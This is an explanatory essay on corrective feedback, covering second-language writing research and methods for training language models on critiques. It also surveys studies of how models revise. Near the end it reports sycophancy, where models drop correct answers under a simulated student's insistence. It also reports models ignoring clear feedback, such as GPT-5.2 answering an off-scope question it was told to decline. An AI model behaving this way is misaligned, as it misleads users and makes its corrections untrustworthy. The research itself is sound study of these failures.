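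The main weakness of these studies is that they are narrow. The two uses follow a simple rule, and the learners received feedback on little else. Most teachers correct everything, and Meng cites critics who doubt that such results apply much to a normal class. Practice may also explain some of the gains. In a 2009 experiment by Sheen and colleagues with 80 learners, students who did the writing tasks without feedback outperformed a control group. Students who had their article errors corrected did better still, and also improved on four other features that nobody had corrected. Students who had their errors in all five features corrected did not do significantly better than the control group. Sheen thought that too many corrections at once might be hard to absorb. Close attention to one feature may also have made students more careful in general.

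### Why the meta-analyses disagree

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. It first converts each result into an effect size, usually the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation. An effect size of 0.5 means that students whose writing was corrected scored, on average, half a standard deviation higher than students whose writing was not.

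Meta-analyses have not settled the argument. In *The Effectiveness of Error Correction*, Truscott discusses 18 meta-analyses of spoken and written correction, whose average effects range from −0.155, a very slight harm, to 1.16, a large benefit. The lowest figure comes from his own 2007 analysis, and the highest from a 2006 analysis by Russell and Spada.

Truscott argues that the results differ because the analysts asked different questions. Russell and Spada included three studies in which students only revised a text or corrected one they were given. In one of them, students looked for errors that the researcher had planted in a newspaper article, and one group saw the errors underlined. The effects in these three studies were very large (1.98, 1.25 and 2.18), but they measure how well people can use a correction in front of them and don't measure later writing. Truscott also found that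 Russell and Spada had entered one result with the wrong sign, as 0.74 instead of −0.74, and had left out three relevant studies with effects near or below zero.

The calculation below uses his figures to check how much these decisions matter. It gives equal weight to the 15 studies in Russell and Spada's analysis, which is only an approximation.

| Change to the analysis | Average effect |
|---|---|
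| As published | 1.16 |
| Remove the three studies that did not measure learning | 1.00 |
| Correct the sign of one result | 0.88 |
| Add the three omitted studies | 0.66 |

So mixing revision with learning inflated the average, but it explains less of the disagreement than one might expect from Truscott's argument. Even after all three changes, the effect is well above zero and not far from the 0.54 that Kang and Han (2015), in *The Efficacy of Written Corrective Feedback in Improving L2 Written Accuracy*, found across 21 studies of written correction. An effect of that size is small by the usual standards of second-language research.

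The rest of the gap comes from Truscott's stricter definition of learning. He wanted to know whether correction helps people use a language correctly when they are trying to say something, so he excluded studies that tested a grammar point with special exercises, which covers most of the research on articles. He notes that in almost all of those studies, the final test used the same exercise as the training. His comparison of corrected and uncorrected students used only five studies. Kang and Han also made debatable choices. They left out two studies because students had received conferences as well as written feedback, and included one by Chandler in which the comparison group had also received feedback.

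Truscott gives most weight to the finding that studies with longer treatments report smaller effects, a relation he calls clear and strong. If correction works, more of it should work better. ELT Research Bites' *Written Feedback*, which describes Kang and Han's analysis for teachers, reports the same pattern but adds that it was not statistically significant. Longer studies also tend to take place in ordinary classes and use freer writing tasks, as Truscott observes, so the length of the treatment may not be the cause. Proficiency was the only learner characteristic that Kang and Han found to have a clear influence. Advanced learners gained more, and the effect for beginners was negative, though that figure came from a single study.

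Truscott says that he is biased and wrote the paper to show that correction does not work. His criticism of the other analyses is mostly sound, but five studies are too few for their average to support his own conclusion, and his 2007 analysis predates the Dutch trial, which used free writing and two control groups. The most reasonable reading is that correction gives a modest gain in accuracy on new writing that resembles the old, and that the gain over months of ordinary teaching is uncertain. Even a true effect of 0.54 would be just about compatible with Truscott and Hsu's results from 47 students.

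Long-term evidence remains scarce. *A research synthesis of unfocused feedback studies in the L2 writing classroom* covers 40 studies in which teachers did not limit correction to selected errors. Only 10 of them had usable figures from a delayed test.

### Revising without the corrections in view

In most of these experiments, students revised with the feedback in front of them, so they could copy a correction without thinking about it. Roshan (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Revision Without Access to Corrections on Learning Development*, took the feedback away before students revised. A hundred learners of English worked on the simple passive, as in "the letter was sent". Some received direct corrections and others an explanation of the rule. For each type of feedback, one group then revised its text and another did not.

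The students who had not revised were more accurate on the immediate test, but those who had revised kept their accuracy for longer. Roshan suggests that revising from memory made them process the feedback more deeply. This would fit the familiar finding that people retain what they have had to recall better than what they have only reread. But the experiment did not observe what the students were thinking, so the explanation is a guess.

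When the test is given matters, because a researcher who had stopped after the immediate test would have concluded that revising does harm. The feedback itself seems to have helped in either case. In an earlier article on the same four treatments, also with 100 students, Roshan (2021) reported that a single round of feedback improved accuracy immediately and over time in every group that received it.

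Chandler's 2003 study, which Kang and Han included, also suggests that acting on a correction helps. As Meng describes it, 31 music students learning English wrote five autobiographical essays over a semester, and a teacher underlined the errors in all of them. Fifteen students had to correct their errors before starting the next essay, and sixteen did not. Only those who made corrections were significantly more accurate on the fifth essay. Because every student had errors underlined, the study cannot show that correction works better than no correction, as Truscott and others object. It can still show that underlining achieves little if students do nothing about it. But it cannot show that revising itself caused the improvement, because the other students did not have to pay attention to the underlines at all until the study was over.

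### Learning by commenting on other people's essays

If students learn more when they have to find and solve a problem themselves, writing comments might teach them more than using comments does. Lundstrom and Baker (2009), in *To give is better than to receive*, tested this with 91 learners of English in nine classes. Four classes, the givers, spent the semester commenting on other students' essays and received no comments from classmates. The other five, the receivers, practised using comments and wrote none.

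Both groups worked on the same sample essays by students from outside their classes, according to *How does giving comments in peer assessment affect students?*, a detailed account of the study on a University of British Columbia blog. The receivers did not get comments on their own essays, although the study's title suggests they did. If an essay had a weak thesis statement, the givers wrote a suggestion for improving it in the margin, while the receivers were given a suggestion and used it to rewrite the statement. Lundstrom and Baker used sample essays so that everyone would face the same problems. Their study therefore compares diagnosing faults in someone else's text with repairing faults that another reader has diagnosed, and does not test the value of comments on one's own work.

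The study measured learning with a 30-minute timed essay at the start of the semester and another at the end. Two raters scored each essay out of ten for organisation, development, cohesion, structure, vocabulary and mechanics, and a third rater stepped in when their scores differed by more than a point. Students wrote the essays unaided on a new task, and the scoring covered far more than grammar.

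Among the beginners, the givers improved more than the receivers, particularly in organisation, development and cohesion. Among the intermediate students, there was no significant difference overall. When Lundstrom and Baker looked separately at the intermediate students taking their first English course in the United States, they found that the givers did gain more. They took this to mean that commenting helps people who are new to it. The blog's author points out that this wrongly assumes nobody practises peer review outside the United States.

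The study also assigned whole classes to one role or the other, which is a weakness because with nine classes a good teacher or a keen group could skew the result. The finding still fits the Taiwanese one rather well. Both the receivers and the students with underlined errors practised repairing faults that someone else had found. In a timed essay students have to find the faults themselves, and only the givers had practised this.

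### How little of the evidence concerns argument

Nearly everything known about transfer from written feedback concerns grammar and spelling in a second language, and much of it concerns just two uses of "a" and "the". There is little evidence on argument and structure. Of the experiments described here, only Lundstrom and Baker's found gains in organisation and development on a new essay, and only for some of the students. A gain in accuracy also doesn't guarantee better writing in other respects. In a second study of 20 students, Chandler found that accuracy improved significantly over a semester, but raters saw only a small difference in overall quality between the first essay and the last.

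Even studies that include comments on content tend to measure grammar. In 2001 Fazio randomly assigned 112 fifth-graders at a French-language school in Montreal to receive corrections, comments on content or both in a journal they wrote every week for four months. She then measured their accuracy on two points of grammar. Neither kind of feedback improved accuracy much. Her measure could not detect whether the comments on content had made the children's later entries more interesting or better organised.

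Part of the reason is practical. Grammatical errors are easy to count, and the same kinds recur in almost any text. A flaw in an argument is usually specific to one essay. Sommers's student, for example, will not meet the contradiction about nuclear power again in an essay on school uniforms. The student could carry over the habit of checking whether two claims are compatible, but a researcher would need several later essays and trained readers to see whether the student had acquired it.

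Software that comments on student essays could make such research cheaper, since it can give one group of students the same kind of comment on argument and withhold it from a control group. But a trial that scores only the revised draft will have the same limitation as the early studies of grammar correction, and would have counted the students in Taiwan as having improved.

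## How written critique is turned into a change in a model

A developer who wants a critique to affect a model's later work has to choose which text training should make more likely and what the model sees when it produces that text. The island puzzle from the first section shows how much these choices matter.

The prompt, x, is the puzzle, in which A says, "We are both knaves." The model's first answer, y₀, is "A says that both are knaves. That could be true. So both are knaves." The critique, c, is that A would then be a knave telling the truth. In the revision, y₁, the model gives its reasoning and the correct solution, that A is a knave and B is a knight.

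Below, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy generates y given only x, and π(y | x, y₀, c) is the probability that it generates y given x, its first answer y₀ and the critique c. Training on an answer means adjusting the weights to raise the logarithm of that answer's probability. A model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm is convenient because it turns that product into a sum.

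### Training on the revised answer

The simplest method is to train the model on the revision and discard the critique. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, developed an idea they had first tried in 2022 and called it imitation learning from language feedback. Their task was to summarise Reddit posts. An annotator commented on the most important shortcoming of a model's summary, and the model used the comment to write five revisions. To choose among these, Scheurer and colleagues asked the model whether each revision incorporated the feedback, and scored it by the probability of a "Yes":

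R = p(Yes) ÷ [p(Yes) + p(No)]

They averaged this score over five wordings of the question, kept the best revision as y₁, and adjusted the weights to maximise

log π(y₁ | x)

Neither the critique nor the first answer appears in this formula, so the model learns to write the revision as a first attempt.

The formula simplifies a more ambitious goal, a policy that produces better answers with higher probability. Nobody can sample from this ideal policy directly, so Scheurer and colleagues sampled revisions instead. In principle, each revision should be weighted by how much more likely the ideal policy is to produce it than the revision process was. They could not compute these weights, so they assumed that the revision process was equally likely to produce any of its samples, and favored quality so strongly that the best-scoring revision received all the weight.

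For the puzzle, the training example would consist of the question and the revised solution, so it would include the critique's point only as far as the revision repeats it. A revision containing only "A is a knave and B is a knight" would fit the critique just as well, but it would give the model an answer to imitate without any reasoning.

The result also depends heavily on which revision is selected, and the scoring used to select it was rather weak. Human evaluators preferred the selected revision to a randomly chosen one 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time. Scheurer and colleagues did not adopt the length rule, which they considered specific to the task, but the comparison shows how easily a selection rule can favour a feature not mentioned in the critique.

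They paid people to write the comments. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had the model criticise itself instead. They started with a model that earlier training had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. They then drew one of 16 written principles at random, asked the model to criticise its answer in the light of it, and asked for a rewritten answer. They repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts. Finally, they took a model with no training as an assistant and trained it on the prompts and all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it would be useful as well as harmless. The critiques and principles do not appear in these training examples. (A second stage used reinforcement learning with a grader that had learned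 from a model's judgements.)

For the puzzle, a principle might be an instruction to identify any step that breaks the rules about knights and knaves. This specifies the kind of fault to look for, but the model still has to find the faulty step, "That could be true", on its own.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary by having models revise their answers without criticising them first. A separate model, trained on human judgements, scored the harmlessness of revisions made with and without critiques. Small models' revisions were generally more harmless when the models wrote a critique first. For large models the advantage was slight at best, and the paper in one place describes it as not noticeable.

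Their printed samples suggest why. In one, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision advises against theft, mentions that it is illegal and suggests food banks. In its second critique, the model writes that this response is perfect. In the third, it writes that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which the answer already does. In the fourth, it writes that the talk of illegality is too intense for young children, although the user had not mentioned any. The random draw had probably produced a principle about children. The request for a revision already told the model to remove harmful content, so a model that could recognise the harm hardly needed the critique, and a poor critique did little damage.

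The result resembles Fathman and Whalley's finding that students improved their content on a second try without any comments. It may not hold for the puzzle, where an instruction to remove errors does not identify the wrong step. The test also compared revisions, not models trained on them, so it does not show whether training on revisions written after a critique produces a better model than training on revisions written without one. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques anyway, partly because critiques may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

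### Learning which answers fit which comments

A developer can also keep the critique and train on the flawed answer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, put the comment in front of the prompt and trained the model to produce the answer that the comment was about. In the puzzle, the model would see the objection about a knave telling the truth, then the question, and would learn to write the original wrong answer. Training maximises

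log π(y₀ | x, c)

A model can be trained even on its mistakes, because it learns which kind of answer goes with which kind of comment. To get a good answer later, the user puts praise, such as "Correct and clear", in front of the question, and the model writes the kind of answer that earns praise. Luo and colleagues call a model trained this way a feedback-conditional policy.

Bayes' rule gives the behaviour that this training aims at. Let π_ref be the original policy and p(c | x, y) the probability that the critic responds to answer y with comment c. Then

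π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × p(c | x, y)

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by the chance that it would attract the comment, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the original model solves the puzzle 10% of the time, and the critic praises 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Correct answers then make up 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%, of all praised answers. A model that had learned the relation perfectly would be right that often when given praise, even without having been shown a revised answer. If a careless critic praised half of the wrong answers instead of 5%, the figure would be only 17%.

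Reinforcement learning could in theory reach the same policy by using the log probability of praise as the reward and penalizing movement away from the original policy. But a developer who collects comments from people cannot calculate how likely those people were to make them. Luo and colleagues' formula needs only the comments.

The researchers trained the model in two stages. In the first, they used one correct and one wrong answer to each problem, with comments from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. In the second, they put praise in front of new problems, collected the model's answers, obtained new comments on them, and trained the model on each answer with its new comment. If praise had led to a wrong answer, that answer now appeared with criticism, so the model could learn that the answer did not fit the praise.

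After the first stage, the model solved 68.5% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH500 when it was given a fully positive comment and 17.1% when it was given a fully negative one. The original model had solved 63.8%. The comments clearly controlled the model's behaviour, but at that point most of the effect was a drop in accuracy when the comment was negative.

In the second stage, when the praise mentioned concision, answers became shorter and training less stable. Luo and colleagues suspect a loop in which short answers received comments calling them concise, and training on those comments shortened the answers further. They had to filter out comments about length.

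This family of methods keeps the full text of the critique and trains the model to produce the original answer that the critique describes, not a corrected one. The model is therefore never trained to correct an answer, so Tayal and colleagues are not quite right that these methods teach a mapping from critique to correction.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) had already used much the same training formula. The formula worked with short preset comments, such as "Excellent" and "Horrible", derived from a grader's scores. When GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote free comments on summaries, the summaries did not improve. GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary, which Abadal Lloret and colleagues thought might be the reason. Bayes' rule supports this explanation, because if a critic's comments hardly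 depend on the answer, p(c | x, y) is about the same for every answer and the comment changes almost nothing.

### Attaching criticism to particular words

A comment usually concerns only part of an answer, whereas an ordinary reward applies to all of it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, used critiques to give each token its own reward. They had the OpenAI model GPT-4o reason about an answer, write a critique, and then quote the good and poor passages that the critique identified. From these examples they trained a smaller model to do the same, and used it as the grader. Each token in a good passage receives a reward δ of +1, each token in a poor passage receives −1, and the rest receive 0. The weights then change in the direction

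Σ δₜ ∇ log π(tokenₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Here ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises a token's log probability fastest, and the sum is over all tokens in the answer.

In the puzzle, the grader might mark "A says that both are knaves" as good, since it is accurate, and the other two sentences as poor. A single negative reward for the whole answer would have discouraged all three. The marks still keep only the location of the fault and a plus or minus sign from the critique. They omit the reason, that A would be a knave telling the truth, and the correction. A negative reward makes "That could be true" less likely without indicating what to write instead.

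Wang and colleagues put these rewards into PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO also credits each token for rewards that come later in the answer, discounting them by distance. At a typical discount of 0.95 per token, a reward at the end of an answer counts for 0.95²⁰, or 36%, at a token twenty places earlier. A reward attached to that token counts in full, about 2.8 times as much. Wang and colleagues describe this as making feedback nearly three times as effective for early tokens, but the calculation measures the size of the signal, not how much the model learns from it.

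The method depends on the grader finding the right passages. On code, GPT-4o had also marked 84% of the tokens that the grader marked as poor, and the grader found 71% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked. On general questions, the figures were only 46% and 22%, so more than half of the negative rewards fell on tokens that GPT-4o had not criticised.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o label passages without writing any reasoning first. The resulting model averaged 59.2% on four coding tests, compared with 66.1% for the full method. They concluded that language feedback is essential, not just the labels. But the model being trained received only numbers in both cases, so the written reasoning must have helped by producing better labels.

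### Why rewarding both attempts is not enough

Reinforcement learning can also reward the revision. Song and colleagues distinguish two objectives for this kind of training. Let R(x, y) be the reward for an answer, 1 or 0 in the puzzle, and let E stand for the average over many prompts and attempts. The two-turn objective is the average total reward for the first answer and the revision:

J_two = E[R(x, y₀) + R(x, y₁)]

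The single-turn objective is the average reward for an answer that the model writes from the prompt alone:

J_one = E[R(x, y)]

Training can raise J_two without raising J_one. Song and colleagues end most exchanges as soon as an answer is correct, so a model that always solves the puzzle on its first try and a model that always fails at first but succeeds after the critique both earn a total reward of 1. Their algorithm allows a discount on the second reward, which gives the first model a higher total, but the second model can still earn most of the reward.

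The individual updates lead to the same conclusion. In each turn, the algorithm multiplies ∇ log π for the answer by an advantage, A, which measures how much better the attempt did than the average of its group. For the revision, the update is

A × ∇ log π(y₁ | x, y₀, c)

This makes the revision more likely when the critique is in the prompt. The first answer's advantage depends on the total reward for the exchange, so a wrong first answer can receive a positive advantage if the revision succeeds. Suppose all four first answers in a group are wrong and two of them lead to correct revisions. The average total is 0.5, and those two exchanges score above it, so training makes their wrong first answers more likely. Because the two turns share the same weights, training on revisions may also improve first answers, but the objective doesn't require it.

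In one experiment, Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. In two-turn training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, this made little difference to the model's first answers, which it gave before seeing any feedback.

### Training first attempts on revised answers

Song and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, self-distillation, treats the revision as the answer that the model should have written in the first place. The model writes y₁ with the critique in view, and the update changes the probability of writing it without the critique:

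A × ∇ log π(y₁ | x)

As in Scheurer and colleagues' method, the critique affects the model only by changing the revision. The main difference is the use of an advantage, which can be negative, so training can also make bad revisions less likely.

Strictly speaking, revisions are the wrong sample for estimating J_one, because the critique makes correct answers more common than they would be without it. A weight for each revision can correct for this:

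w = π(y₁ | x) ÷ π(y₁ | x, y₀, c)

The average of w × R over the revisions is the sum of w × R for each revision times that revision's probability, π(y₁ | x, y₀, c). This probability cancels the denominator of w, which leaves the sum of π(y₁ | x) × R(x, y₁), and that sum is J_one.

In practice these weights vary too much, because each is a product over all the tokens and small differences compound. If each token of a 200-token revision is 5% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035. A few revisions with large weights then dominate the average. Song and colleagues tried limiting the weights, then left them out, which made training more stable. Without the weights, the update no longer follows J_one exactly, because it gives full credit to revisions that the unaided model would almost never write. This is arguably an advantage, since the critique was meant to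 produce such answers.

Each revision's advantage is measured against a baseline, usually the average reward of all the revisions in the group. When the critiques work so well that every revision is correct, the average is 1, every advantage is 0, and the first answer gets no training signal from the revisions. If each revision succeeds with probability p, all N revisions in a group receive the same reward with probability pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.95 and groups of eight, that happens 66% of the time.

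Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first answers instead:

A = R(x, y₁) − average of R(x, y₀) over the group

Suppose one of eight first answers to the puzzle is correct and all eight revisions are. With the usual baseline, every revision has an advantage of 0. With the first-turn baseline, every revision has an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and the signal fades only as the first answers improve. Another option is to subtract only the reward of the revision's own first answer, but this tends to be noisier and gives no credit to a good revision when the first answer was already correct.

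The first-turn baseline cannot help if every first answer and every revision fails. If all the first answers fail but some revisions succeed, wrong revisions have an advantage of 0, so the method in effect trains only on the correct ones. Song and colleagues prove that the baseline does not bias the estimate of J_one, because the model earns the first-turn rewards before it writes the revisions. But the proof assumes the weights that the final algorithm leaves out, so the case for that algorithm is mainly experimental. The algorithm keeps the ordinary two-turn updates and adds the self-distillation update to them.

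### Predicting the critique

The second remedy, feedback modelling, trains the model to write the critique. The model sees the puzzle, its own first answer and a request for feedback, and learns to predict what the critic wrote. The loss is

L = −log π(c | x, y₀)

Training maximises J_two − λL, where λ sets how much the prediction counts. In the puzzle, the model would learn to follow "That could be true" with the objection that A would then be a knave telling the truth. The whole critique becomes a training target, including the reason it gives, which Text2Grad discards.

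This loss doesn't train the model on corrected answers, so it can affect first answers only through the weights that answering and criticising share. The case for it is strongest when success is rare. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct, the model needs roughly 1,000 attempts before the reward gives a usable signal, but every failed attempt comes with a critique, each token of which provides a signal. Song and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, predicting critiques changes parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect. The proof covers a simplified model early in training and assumes that the critiques are varied enough to be informative. A changed representation may not produce better answers, so experiments are needed to measure the effect on unaided work.

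A model that has learned to predict critiques can also criticise its own drafts. A user can therefore take its first answer or let it criticise and revise that answer several times.

### What the methods train and what they need later

Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how much of the critique's language they keep, from the full text to a single score. The table shows that the amount kept is separate from whether the model needs a critique when people use it.

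| Method | Training target | Critique at use |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning from language feedback | The selected revision, from the prompt alone | None |
| Constitutional AI, first stage | All the revisions, from the prompt alone | None |
| Feedback-conditional training | The original answer, from the prompt and a comment on that answer | General praise in the prompt |
| Text2Grad | The original answer, with a reward for each token | None |
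| Two-turn reinforcement learning | High-scoring exchanges, with the critique in view for the revision | Needed for the revision |
| Self-distillation | The revision, from the prompt alone, in addition to two-turn training | None |
| Feedback modelling | The critique, from the prompt and first answer, in addition to two-turn training | None, or the model's own |

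## How models revise when they are given a critique

Several of these methods train a model on its own revisions, so the model can learn from a critique only what it used in the revision. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much models use critiques under near-ideal conditions. A solver model attempted a problem. If it got the answer wrong, a critic wrote feedback and the solver tried again, for up to ten rounds. The critic could see the correct answer, a worked solution where one existed, and all earlier attempts. A filter masked the final answer in the feedback so that the solver could not copy it.

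There were three levels of feedback. The simplest was the sentence "The answer is wrong!" At the second level, the solver was given the correct answer and explained its own mistake, but it did not have the answer when it tried again. At the third, GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the explanation.

Richer feedback helped most on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only whether its answer was right. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points.

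Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy each solver would have reached if it had used all the feedback it received. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below that level on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the shortfall there is roughly five to seven problems.

Poor feedback was seldom the reason errors remained after the last round. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, classified the remaining errors of two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Depending on the task and the version, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, which Jiang and colleagues call feedback resistance, and at most 31% to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked.

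"Resistance" may overstate the models' stubbornness, because the label also covers a solver that accepts the feedback but cannot carry it out. In one task, solvers had to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16, and none got more than 20% right. Multiple-choice tests provide better evidence of stubbornness. With four options, a solver could reach the right answer by its fourth attempt just by ruling out each rejected one, yet the models kept returning to the same one or two answers. Accuracy improved when Jiang and colleagues sampled 25 answers at a time and discarded those the solver had already tried, but it still fell short of their estimate.

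They also tested several explanations for this resistance to correction and found no support for any of them. A solver's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether it would correct the answer. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant on subjects with popular Wikipedia pages, which probably appeared more often in its training data. Problems that required more steps did not produce noticeably more resistance. Different models failed to correct their answers on different questions, so the questions alone cannot explain the resistance.

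### Whether newer models still fall short

In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller shortfall. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems from law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. After each attempt, they told the model which requirements it had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 met every requirement on 19% of the problems on the first attempt and 98% by the fifth, though GPT-5 reached only 79%.

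Claude 3.7, which had stalled on AIME, reached 93% here, so newer models are not the main reason for the better result, and the feedback probably is. Most of the checklists came from reference answers, so telling a model which item it missed can come close to telling it what the answer should contain. Jiang and colleagues' filter was meant to prevent this.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat on newer models. It tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, with up to five attempts per task. On about 30 tasks that require specialist knowledge, five independent attempts solved at most about 14%. With critiques between attempts, Opus 4.7 went from solving none of the tasks to half.

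The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them. It classified 22% of the revisions as addressing none of the feedback, 34% as addressing some and 44% as addressing all. Even revisions in the last group often failed, because the revising model fixed one fault but broke a requirement it had already met.

In one case, GPT-5.2 kept revising its answer without fixing the problem identified in the feedback. Its instructions were to advise on side jobs and decline other questions. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, the model answered, and the feedback was that it should have declined. In its later attempts, the model still argued that painting matters and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits and then to painting commissions. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback on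 this task, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

The results also depended on what the critic knew. For the specialist tasks, the table shows how many of the requirements missed in the first attempt were met in the best later attempt.

| What the model saw before trying again | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict that they had failed | 34.4% |
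| A critique from a critic without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique from a critic with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

On these tasks, a critique from an uninformed critic helped no more than starting over. In programming, however, the verdict alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate 17 to 26 points above that of independent attempts, because the model could work out why its code had failed.

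Neither study repeats the AIME test or estimates a ceiling, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 15 to 25 points. The shortfall clearly still exists, but it seems to depend at least as much on the task and the critic as on how new the model is.

These studies also don't show how much of the improvement the critique caused. To measure this, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had Gemini 3 Flash add errors to existing answers, producing 2,000 faulty ones. They then asked the same model and a much smaller one, Qwen3-8B, to improve the faulty answers with and without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, a difference of only about nine points. Qwen3-8B repaired 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. Complaints from real conversations were harder to satisfy,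 and there feedback raised Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate from 70% to 89%. A model measured these repair rates by checking each repair against the feedback, because judges that simply compare two answers often miss real corrections.

### Second answers that barely change

A model can also return almost the same text after a critique. In Yen and colleagues' programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the attempt that had just failed. The figure was 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and zero for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

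*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) had reported a related problem two years earlier. The only comment Gemini 1.5 Flash received on its own solutions to mathematics problems was a standard instruction, which said that the solution might contain an error and asked the model to correct any it found. Sommers would have recognised this as an interchangeable comment, since it fits a right answer as well as a wrong one. Before any special training, the instruction lowered accuracy from 52.6% on the first answer to 41.4% on the second.

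Kumar and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on examples of correction. The most successful version was trained on wrong answers paired with right ones, and its second answers were only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than its first. When they added pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model to keep correct answers, it scored 55.0% on both attempts, and no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

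The researchers measured how much the models changed their solutions using edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They divided it by the combined length of the two texts. If two 100-word solutions differ in a single word, the ratio, counted in words, is 1 ÷ 200, or 0.005. If they have nothing in common, it is 0.5. The original model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, while the fine-tuned models made small edits and often none. The ratio does not measure changes in meaning, but the accuracy figures confirm that few of these small edits were corrections.

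Ordinary reinforcement learning did not solve the problem. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, the first improved along with it and the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward either by learning to find and repair its errors or by learning to get the first answer right and then repeat it. The training objective does not favour repairing errors, but on new problems a model that has learned only to repeat its first answer will also repeat its mistakes.

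Their remedy, SCoRe, has two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and imposes a penalty if the model's first answers drift away from those of the original model. The model can no longer earn more by improving its first answer and repeating it, so it has to make useful changes. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for the revision:

bonus = α × [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)]

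As before, y₀ is the first answer, y₁ is the revision, and R is the reward, either 1 or 0. If α is 2, a revision that corrects a wrong answer earns 2 extra points, and one that makes a right answer wrong loses 2 points. Repeating an answer earns no bonus.

After this training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first answer to 64.4% on the second. The original model had lost 11.2 points between its two answers, so this is an improvement of 15.6 points. Most of the improvement, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 15.8% of problems before the training and 1.4% after. The share of problems on which the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On programming problems, that share rose more, from 7.9% to 15.2%. Both stages of the training contributed, since in mathematics the gain between the two answers fell from 4.4 points to 2.2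 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus.

SCoRe needs a model that already makes real changes some of the time. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights. When this model's second attempt at a program was wrong, it was almost unchanged from the first (a change ratio of 0.05 or less) in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The first stage of SCoRe training uses a penalty to keep the model's first answer from changing. If the two answers are nearly the same, the penalty also keeps the second from changing, and the reward in this stage collapsed to zero. The collapse did not happen when Cho and colleagues removed the penalty or first fine-tuned the model to write a different second answer.

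The old draft may also contribute just by being in the prompt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports on six small models that call software tools. Once a failed call and its error message were in the transcript, all six became more likely to write the same call again. They reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the text of the call, and the error message did little to offset it. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) describes small coding models that did worse after seeing their failed code than when they started again. Adding verified facts about the failure only brought them back to the level they reached by starting again.

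### Giving way to a mistaken critique

The opposite failure is to change a correct answer because someone objects to it. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to the user at the expense of the truth. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on problems about trusses, the triangulated frames that hold up bridges and roofs. It gave each model a correct solution and a message from a simulated student who insisted that the solution was wrong. The student said that friends, professors and the answer key all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was.

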